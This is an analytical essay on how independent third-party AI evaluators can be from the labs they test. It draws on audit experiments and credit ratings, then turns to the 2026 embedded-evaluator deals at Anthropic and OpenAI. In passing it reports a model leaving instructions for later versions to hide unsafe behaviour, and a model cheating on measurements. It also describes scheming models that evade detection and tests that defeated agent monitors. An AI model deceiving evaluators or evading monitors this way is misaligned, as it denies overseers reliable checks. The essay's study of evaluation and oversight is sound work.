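An evaluator that needs a lab's permission to test the next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one. It can do this without lying. It might spend a few days less trying to draw out the model's abilities, skip the test most likely to go badly, or write "limited evidence" where a stricter colleague would write "clear evidence". Each of these choices is easy to defend on its own, so someone reading a single report would probably not notice the leniency.

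### When leniency pays

Suppose an evaluator finds something worrying. If it writes a harsh report, it loses future business worth V with probability q. If it writes a lenient one, it keeps the business, but with probability p somebody exposes the report as too soft and the evaluator loses reputation worth R. An evaluator that cared only about money would choose the smaller expected loss, so it would write the lenient report when qV is greater than pR.

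As an invented example, suppose the lab's business is worth $10 million to the evaluator (V) and a harsh report has a 0.3 chance of losing it (q). The evaluator's reputation is worth $20 million (R), and a lenient report has a 0.1 chance of being exposed (p). The harsh report then costs 0.3 × $10 million, or $3 million on average, and the lenient one costs 0.1 × $20 million, or $2 million. The evaluator does better financially by being lenient, even though its reputation is worth twice as much as the business. The two costs are equal if the chance of exposure is 0.15. If it rises to 0.2, the lenient report costs $4 million and the harsh one is the better choice. The harsh report is also the better choice if somebody other than the lab assigns evaluators, because q is then zero and a harsh report costs nothing.

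Both probabilities are easy to misread. Labs stop working with evaluators for many reasons, and q covers only the extra risk that comes from being harsh. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* noted that METR's special access to models seemed to lapse after early 2023. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lapse like that is a punishment, and the evaluator may not be able to either. For p to be high, the danger has to be real and become apparent, and someone has to trace it to a weak evaluation, so p may be tiny when the danger is a rare catastrophe.

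The model leaves out conscience, which probably matters a lot to people who took up this work because they worry about AI. But even if all evaluators write exactly what they believe, a lab can keep inviting back the ones whose opinions are mildest.

### Access as a form of payment

METR takes no money from labs, but the same calculation applies to it, with access in place of fees. For a nonprofit, V is the value of testing the next model before release, including the research it makes possible and the influence, recruits and donations that tend to follow. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side."

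Chan thought this arrangement also led to short testing windows and limited access. Some testers told Axios that they now had days with a model, down from weeks. A lab that dislikes an evaluator can therefore give it less time or a lower usage cap instead of cutting it off, which also makes it harder for the evaluator to find anything alarming. The next report may then be milder even if the evaluator didn't decide to soften it.

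Working with several labs makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, though each lab still has some leverage. The four labs in METR's Frontier Risk Report, for example, could each approve what non-public evidence METR used.

Chan's remark is good evidence that evaluators feel the pressure, but it doesn't show that any of them gave in to it. METR's dealings with Anthropic suggest that q can be fairly low, since Anthropic let METR work inside the company only months after METR criticised its February risk report. But METR had agreed that the risk itself was low, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen to an evaluator that told a lab to cancel a launch.

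A charitable mission may make the pressure harder to notice. An evaluator that wants a fee knows that money tempts it, but a nonprofit can sincerely believe that gentler wording serves safety because nobody competent will test the next model if the nonprofit loses access. Sometimes this will be true, but the nonprofit can make the same argument in every evaluation, and it always favours the lab.

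### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when clients choose their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants that could cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The plants hired and paid the auditors. The system had formal safeguards, such as a limit of three consecutive years with one client and loss of certification for false reports, but the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting readings they had not taken.

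In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different system. For two years, about half of 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, chosen at random, had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the work and left a small profit. Teams from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

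Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked readings at some of the plants under the old rules. About 44% of the true readings there were above the legal limit, but the auditors had reported only about 16% as above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 73% of readings as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% in the re-checks.

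Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The gap between reported and true compliance shrank from about 29 percentage points to about 5. Some auditors still cheated. At plants under the new rules, 39% of the soot and dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen them. This rules out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest auditors. Auditors in Gujarat could be much more impartial when they had a financial reason to be. This bears on an older argument by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, cited by Duflo and colleagues, that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

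Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It roughly halves if the top 1% of readings are capped, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

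Accurate audits led only the dirtiest plants to cut their pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The other plants probably did not respond because they faced little risk of a penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where a reading was only slightly above it.

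In the model, random assignment and payment from a pool bring q close to zero, re-checks raise p, and the bonus rewards accuracy directly. The experiment tested the whole package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. The pollution auditors reported rose sharply when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised that change separately. They thought the parts needed each other, because without checks an auditor could take the higher fee and report as before, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

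The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the effect might fade, for example if the people doing the re-checks began colluding with the auditors. The results were still convincing enough for Gujarat to adopt random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks across the state in 2015. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, it helped that industry and auditors already agreed the old system wasn't working.

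India has since adopted randomised assignment in national rules that took effect in August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. At the end of that year, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting the agency that would run the scheme. Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment, a research group in New Delhi, told Down To Earth that audit findings are rarely made public, and that without disclosure the audits could become a formality.

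### Credit ratings and competition between evaluators

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until the early 1970s they mostly charged the investors who read the ratings. Cheap photocopying then made it easy to pass ratings around without paying, and the agencies switched to charging the companies that issue the bonds. An issuer wants a high rating, not necessarily an accurate one, because a high rating lowers its borrowing costs.

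Many policymakers have thought that more competition would solve this problem. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested the idea using the growth of Fitch, which became a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than others, so they could compare the older agencies' ratings in industries where competition had increased a lot with those in industries where it had not.

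Where Fitch had a bigger share, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting default. In one comparison, companies with low ("speculative") ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with high ("investment-grade") ratings when competition was weak, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was strong.

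Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition reduced the future profit an agency could expect from a good reputation, so it had less reason to protect that reputation. This corresponds to a fall in R. In the invented example with a 0.2 chance of exposure, the evaluator had good reason to be harsh. If a new rival cuts the value of its reputation from $20 million to $12 million, the expected cost of a lenient report falls to $2.4 million, and leniency is again more profitable. Competition may also raise q, since an unhappy client can go elsewhere.

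The researchers tested whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing anyway. They found no link between its growth and several measures of an industry's borrowing or profits, and they got similar evidence when they predicted its later share from its position in 1995. Others have disputed the result. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined it against the rival view that agencies don't sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings. American studies have not settled the matter.

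Competition has better effects in some other markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that it improved the work of stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from investors and whose forecasts can be checked within months. Bond ratings can take much longer to check, since many bonds are first rated 10 or 20 years before they mature. Who pays and how soon mistakes are discovered may matter more than the number of firms.

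Once a lab releases a model, anybody can look for faults that the evaluators missed. In that way AI evaluation resembles stock analysis, but in other ways it is worse than corporate bond rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's can use public accounts to rate nearly every publicly issued corporate bond in the United States, and they do so whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't avoid a bad rating by declining to hire them. Issuers of more complicated securities, such as bundles of mortgages, can avoid a rating by withholding information, and a lab can do much the same with an unreleased model.

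Whether strict or lenient evaluators win business also depends on what the lab wants. A lab that wants to find a security flaw before hackers do should prefer the evaluator most likely to find it, while a lab that mainly wants a reassuring sentence for its system card will prefer one that is quick, cheap and agreeable. Making evaluation compulsory could increase demand for the second kind of evaluator if labs still chose their own. This is roughly what happened in Gujarat, where plants that had no use for an honest audit were required to buy an audit and looked for the cheapest.

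The prospect of losing business seems to affect an agency's ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

### When auditors also sell advice

An evaluator's stake in a client can include much more than its evaluation fees. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large fees as its consultant. This increased Andersen's stake in Enron, because it could lose the consulting work as well as the audit if it upset Enron's managers.

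Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricts the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. It also put auditors of listed companies under a new oversight body that can investigate them, fine them and decide who may do the work. In the model, the first change lowers V, and the second raises both p and what the auditor loses if exposed. But neither removes q, because the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, though three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, supported such a rule.

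The effect of these changes on accuracy is much harder to determine than in Gujarat, because the law applied to all listed companies at once. The changes are still useful for thinking about evaluators that also have other business. For Accenture, V includes the evaluation fee and its business selling services built on Claude.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Auditors in Gujarat measured a fixed list of pollutants, with standard methods, against a legal limit. A second team could measure the same pollutants at the same spot, typically about ten days later. Large, repeated gaps between the two sets of readings were hard to explain without dishonest reporting.

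AI evaluators have few standards and measurements of this kind. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. If another evaluator had tested the same model and published a very different number, nobody could have told from the difference which evaluator was lenient. Re-checks therefore raise the chance of catching a lenient evaluator much less in AI than they did in Gujarat. A bonus for accuracy would be even harder to arrange, because someone would first have to know the right answer.

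The comparison works better for some AI tests than others. A jailbreak either gets a forbidden answer out of a model or it doesn't, and a second team can try it on the same version. That makes the result easier to re-check than a factory's emissions, which change from day to day. The comparison works worst for broad judgments, such as whether the risk of a model undermining its developer is low, and these are often the findings readers most want.

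Random assignment would also be harder to use with AI evaluators than it was with auditors in Gujarat. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms, and more of them volunteered than the experiment could use. AI evaluators are few and specialised, so a lottery might assign biologists to test a model's hacking skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and learning how a lab works probably takes at least as long. Labs also don't face a regulator like Gujarat's, which had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. More truthful reports might therefore inform the public without changing how labs behave.

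There is no sign that AI evaluators invent results, as some of Gujarat's auditors apparently did, but both can save money in ways that also please the client. An auditor who skipped the laboratory tests saved money and could report a clean plant. An evaluator that puts less effort into elicitation also saves money, and it gets a lower capability score, which the lab will usually find more convenient.

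### Could reputation be enough?

Reputation probably protects AI evaluators better than it protected the auditors in Gujarat. The field is small, and the most careful readers of evaluators' reports are experts who know each other. An evaluator caught covering for a lab could lose its donors and its best staff, many of whom joined to reduce catastrophic risk. In the invented example, raising R from $20 million to $50 million brings the expected cost of a lenient report to $5 million even at the original 0.1 chance of exposure, well above the $3 million cost of being harsh.

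There is some support for this view even in Gujarat. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms at plants that chose their own auditors. A few firms were about right, while the worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations. Fees were about 12% higher at the 75th percentile of accuracy than at the 25th, though with so few firms this could easily be chance. Plants that hired accurate auditors also received fewer costly penalties. The researchers suggest that relatively clean plants hired these auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. A lab that is confident in its model could have the same reason to invite a strict evaluator.

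But the accurate firms were a small part of a market that was unreliable overall. Fifteen of the 17 firms reported less pollution than the re-checks found, although the difference was statistically clear for only seven. A reputation for accuracy helped auditors in the study by Duflo and colleagues partly because the regulator knew which auditors were good. In AI, it is often difficult for anyone to tell which evaluators are good, so a reputation for accuracy may help them less.

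A small field also has disadvantages. There are few labs, so losing one hurts an evaluator more, which raises V. Few people can repeat a difficult evaluation, and they may hesitate to criticise colleagues they hope to work with, which lowers p. If p falls to 0.05, even an evaluator with a $50 million reputation faces an expected loss of only $2.5 million, and leniency becomes profitable again.

Evidence could settle some of this. If reputation matters most, evaluators should keep their access about as often after harsh reports as after mild ones, and those that miss a serious danger should lose work once the danger becomes known. Evaluators should also be as strict with companies that chose them as with companies that had no say in the evaluation. METR's tests of Chinese models are the obvious way to check this last prediction, but there are too few of them for a comparison, and METR had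 less access to those models.

A more direct test would copy Gujarat's re-checks. Researchers could train known faults into some models, mix these models with ordinary ones, and see which faults evaluators found and how plainly they reported them. Some evaluators would expect the developer to decide whether to rehire them, and others would know it had no say. If both groups found the same faults but the first described them more gently, that would be good evidence that being chosen by the client affects what evaluators write. The faults would have to be harmless enough to plant safely, so the test would provide less evidence about the most dangerous ones.

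## What may evaluators see and publish inside the labs?

Even an evaluator that nobody could pressure can report only what the lab lets it see and publish. Until recently, most outside evaluators got API access to a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks. In 2026 several of them asked for access closer to an employee's, including training records and the freedom to talk to staff. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in principle in September. The terms they have since offered differ a good deal from each other, and OpenAI's also differ from what its chief executive promised.

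### Why evaluators want to see more than the finished model

Testing a model just before release makes most sense if the danger starts at release. METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued against this assumption. Labs use new models internally before anyone outside can test them. The Hugging Face attack came mostly from a model OpenAI never meant to release. In a post of 29 September 2026, Apollo Research cited the attack to argue that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught behaviour that arose much earlier in development.

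OpenAI has reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains why such signs might be gone from a finished model. A scheming model escapes detection if it misbehaves only when nobody is likely to notice and its developers can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other situations. An earlier version may be clumsier, or its reasoning may be easier to understand. Suppose a half-trained model writes openly about fooling the program that scores it, and the developer then trains it on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. If the model stops writing about fooling the program, it may have stopped trying to, or it may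 only have stopped mentioning it. Someone who tests the finished model can't tell which, and may never learn that there was a problem.

Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), inspect the training data, and read a log of what went wrong and how the developer responded. This would expose some of a lab's most valuable secrets. Apollo points out that some, such as huge collections of a model's reasoning, are valuable only in bulk, so a lab can keep them on its own machines and limit how much data leaves. Others, such as the design of a model, fit into a few sentences that an evaluator can't unlearn, so a lab has to rely mostly on non-disclosure agreements to protect them. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the short stretch of training between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

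Apollo has an interest in this argument because it plans to run the assessments. It also admits it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to spot during training, and says nobody yet knows how to test for it properly, even with perfect access. But these assessments can run alongside training, so they needn't delay a launch, which removes one of the labs' main practical objections to outside testing.

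The risk also depends on how a company runs its models. An agent is more dangerous if nobody monitors it, and an evaluator can't check a lab's monitoring through an API. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's agent-monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR took a similar approach in its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed four companies as a whole. It plans to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for new models.

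### Two pledges and a one-page accord

Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators in an essay of 12 September 2026, mainly about slowing AI development, and named METR as a suitable choice. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic said embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" the same day.

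Both companies also made promises about publication. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said a few days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

On 29 September President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. According to NPR, the companies agreed, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no rules on how the reviews should work. A company could arguably comply by hiring one firm to briefly review a few documents. Altman had promised much more, and the difference became important when OpenAI announced its terms.

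### Who controls the report?

Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. That was far more control than their September language suggested. The companies worried that people working inside one lab would take its secrets to another. They discussed having lab employees observe the evaluators at work, and banning anyone embedded at one lab from working at a second lab at the same time. Such a ban would be a fairly ordinary precaution, but it would make it harder for the same experts to compare labs.

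Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operated. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

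These replies do not contradict much of Reuters' account. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI's denial concerned approval of the full text, but a company can remove an important finding without approving every sentence. Another person who knew about past dealings with the labs told Reuters that outsiders sometimes need information a lab considers crucial intellectual property in order to judge a model's risk. Redacting such information for honest commercial reasons would hurt readers as much as redacting it to hide a problem.

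Evaluators with a contractual right to publish can also still hold back. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI, which had also redacted non-public information. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they also admitted that, while drafting and editing, they had thought about the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, which was a reasonable concern. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

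### What the labs agreed to

Anthropic explained its terms on 15 October. According to Reuters, it is developing three tiers of access:

- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrowly defined investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier.
- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions.
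- **Third tier:** evaluators have similar publication rights to the second tier, and access much like an employee's. METR is in this tier, with six staff who have Anthropic computers and office space.

It makes sense for a company to give new evaluators less access than those it has worked with for years. But Anthropic decides who gets more access, so SecureBio has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, which must also approve its report.

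OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, and will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

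METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring systems again. ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations OpenAI runs late in training. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

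| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and records | Internal systems, at roughly the level of Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, for agreed claims and periods; OpenAI may withhold items on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | METR: checkpoints and records from one training run. Transluce: models and safety documents that OpenAI approves in advance. Goodfire: "deep access" to internal models and systems |
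| Staff interviews | Anthropic said in September that embedded evaluators could speak with staff | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Discussions with staff where the evaluation needs them; for Transluce, researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance |
| Who selects people | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo and picks the employees; Apollo may suggest names | OpenAI chose the organisations and in many cases approves individual evaluators |
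| Right to publish | No approval needed; Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents or its practices | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions; special rules for what employees say | Findings, once OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information |
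| Right to criticise redactions | METR may question them publicly without revealing what Anthropic withheld | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | OpenAI's standard practice lets evaluators disclose major redactions |
| Main sources | Reuters, Tom's Guide | Mowshowitz, UA.News, Boise State Public Radio | Mowshowitz, Mother Jones, Reuters |

On paper, METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI have fairly similar rights to publish. Both can reach unfavourable conclusions and tell readers when redactions have weakened the public evidence. They differ much more in what they can see. METR starts with broad access to Anthropic's systems, with a few exclusions, while Apollo starts with a list of claims and gets the material OpenAI agrees is relevant to them. If Apollo finds signs of a problem outside those claims, it may need OpenAI's permission to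 pursue it.

This comparison is somewhat too favorable to Anthropic, because METR has the best terms that Anthropic offers. When Anthropic announced its agreement with Faculty in September, the two companies had not yet worked out what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings.

### Approved staff, attestation and three dismissals

Records show only what a company chose to write down, while employees may also know which warnings their managers ignored or which test everyone considers useless. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that interviews help outside researchers find their blind spots: "They tell you what you're missing."

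Apollo can speak freely only with employees on OpenAI's approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the list. That helps if Apollo already knows whom it wants to interview, but much less if an employee has noticed something wrong and doesn't want a manager to know who reported it.

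Apollo also can't publish what an employee says in conversation unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in an official statement, called a formal attestation. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could not report the gap as a finding on the engineer's word alone, but it could tell readers that OpenAI had declined an attestation and explain how that limited its conclusions.

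There is a decent case for this rule, since engineers misremember things and a rumour from one team could end up in a report as a fact about the whole company. But Apollo most needs an engineer's account when the records are incomplete, which is also when it will have the most trouble confirming that account without OpenAI's help. The rule's effect on Apollo's reports therefore depends largely on how often OpenAI refuses. Readers should be able to find that out, because Apollo has the right to disclose refusals.

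The rules on staff contact are especially sensitive because OpenAI recently dismissed three employees who worked on safety. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to the dismissed employees and third parties.

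OpenAI disputed this account, saying it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was completing the contracts. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee might break a confidentiality policy by telling an evaluator something useful. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable rule or punishing people for being too open. Either way, an employee who believes the dismissed researchers has a good reason to tell Apollo less, even about what is on the approved list.

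### Is this "employee-like access"?

Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Von Arx noted that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message each other, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Employees don't normally need approval to discuss work with colleagues, so the evaluators have less access than employees do.

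Mother Jones pointed to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement in which the company acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. It had also asked labs to allow private staff interviews and timely publication.

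In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help develop good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurances about frontier models, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The September accord supports OpenAI's position in a narrow sense, because the company presented the four agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, and they may well fulfil those commitments. Mowshowitz accepts that this is plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge.

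OpenAI can draw a better argument from Apollo's own work. In its July paper on training runs, Apollo recommended starting with small pilots and building trust and security before moving to deeper access. The four-month pilot, with its four defined claims, is close to that proposal. Defined claims also make it harder for either side to conclude vaguely that everything looked fine. Apollo described the pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure.

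No standards define what an embedded evaluator should get, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms are narrower than what Altman pledged, or why METR has broader access at Anthropic, which had no standards to follow either. Altman could have promised a pilot in September but didn't. Still, OpenAI has given evaluators access to training data and unreleased models, though no law required it. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but insists that they don't meet the pledge. The next agreements will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions. If they let evaluators speak to staff who are not on a list and investigate problems outside the agreed claims, the talk of deepening access will have been sincere.

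### Conclusions without most of the evidence

Redactions don't always limit the public's understanding of risk much. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed five redactions, four of which Anthropic had said protected intellectual property. METR found that one of those four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It concluded that disclosing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

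The redactions in METR's November study of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic were much more serious. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence from METR's report of about 100 pages. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

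As a result, readers can examine some of the conclusions far better than others. METR published its estimate of how much faster Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising, with a confidence interval. It also reported that it had seen no significant bottleneck to progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power. That finding bears directly on how soon AI could become much more dangerous, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, as Mowshowitz notes. METR said that it was not confident in its assessment and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, which readers can't see.

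METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Other experts might have read the same evidence differently. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat, he said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

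The roadmap argument is serious, because if a particular way of using AI had doubled the speed of research at one lab, publishing the method could speed up all the others. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous to publish and how much was only commercially valuable. The terms for METR's embedded staff restrict Anthropic more, since it can require only narrowly defined redactions. Those terms might not have changed much in this case, because a rule that covers only methods for speeding up AI development could still cover most of a study of that subject.

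METR's study still deserves a fair amount of trust, partly because METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's August risk report. A reassuring conclusion would be harder to accept with this much evidence missing. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should ask to see the full report, and endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. If Congress kept the report confidential, it could have other experts check METR's reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods to its competitors.

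## What rules would make an evaluator independent of the labs?

Most of the rights outside evaluators have inside Anthropic and OpenAI come from contracts, and a lab can offer worse terms in the next contract. As NPR reported in September 2026, evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on when they deal with companies much more powerful than they are.

Several groups have proposed rules since late 2025, and a few American states have passed laws. Some restrict what evaluators may own and whose money they may take. Others would require labs to undergo testing, or would stop them from choosing their own evaluators. These measures address different temptations. A ban on owning a lab's shares, for example, would still leave evaluators with a reason to please the lab so that it invites them back.

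### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations, published it on 4 December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist for the evaluator to fill in, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report.

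*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions on access, which are fairly demanding. An evaluator should at least be able to put any query it likes to the model, and ideally it can examine the model's internal workings. It also needs enough computing power to repeat and vary its tests, and enough time to be thorough. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, applies this by asking labs for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training. If its access was too limited to judge something, it says so in its public report.

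The lab can still refuse access, and AEF-1 gives the evaluator no way to insist. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on access rights before a review begins, so that a lab can't restrict them once evaluators start investigating something worrying. Adan and colleagues raise the more basic problem that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams who designed their own tests, but depended on others for computing, data or models, never had more than partial independence. They treated a charity's grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder couldn't withdraw it at will, but a company's free credits as only partly under its control. By that standard, METR controls its money but not its access to unreleased models.

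AEF-1 lets evaluators take a lab's money if the lab "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of testing, takes nothing from others, and discloses which it did. It never accepts payment that depends on the results. Refusing such payment stops a lab from buying a good result outright, but an evaluator may still expect a good result to bring more work.

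*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends that lawmakers follow the Forum's guidance on recusal (standing aside because of a conflict of interest). Under that guidance, nobody should work on an evaluation if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in the company being evaluated. For other jobs, the checklist only includes the question of whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". There is also a general duty to disclose potential conflicts of interest "relevant to the evaluation".

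The standard also covers who controls the report. In SecureBio's version, the lab sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but may not remove a result because it looks bad. SecureBio then tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

AEF-1 binds only the evaluators that adopt it, though. SecureBio currently needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of Anthropic's risk report, which is hard to reconcile with AEF-1's principles. An evaluator in that position can decline the work or tell readers about the restriction, but declining leaves the public with no outside review.

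### What the open letter adds

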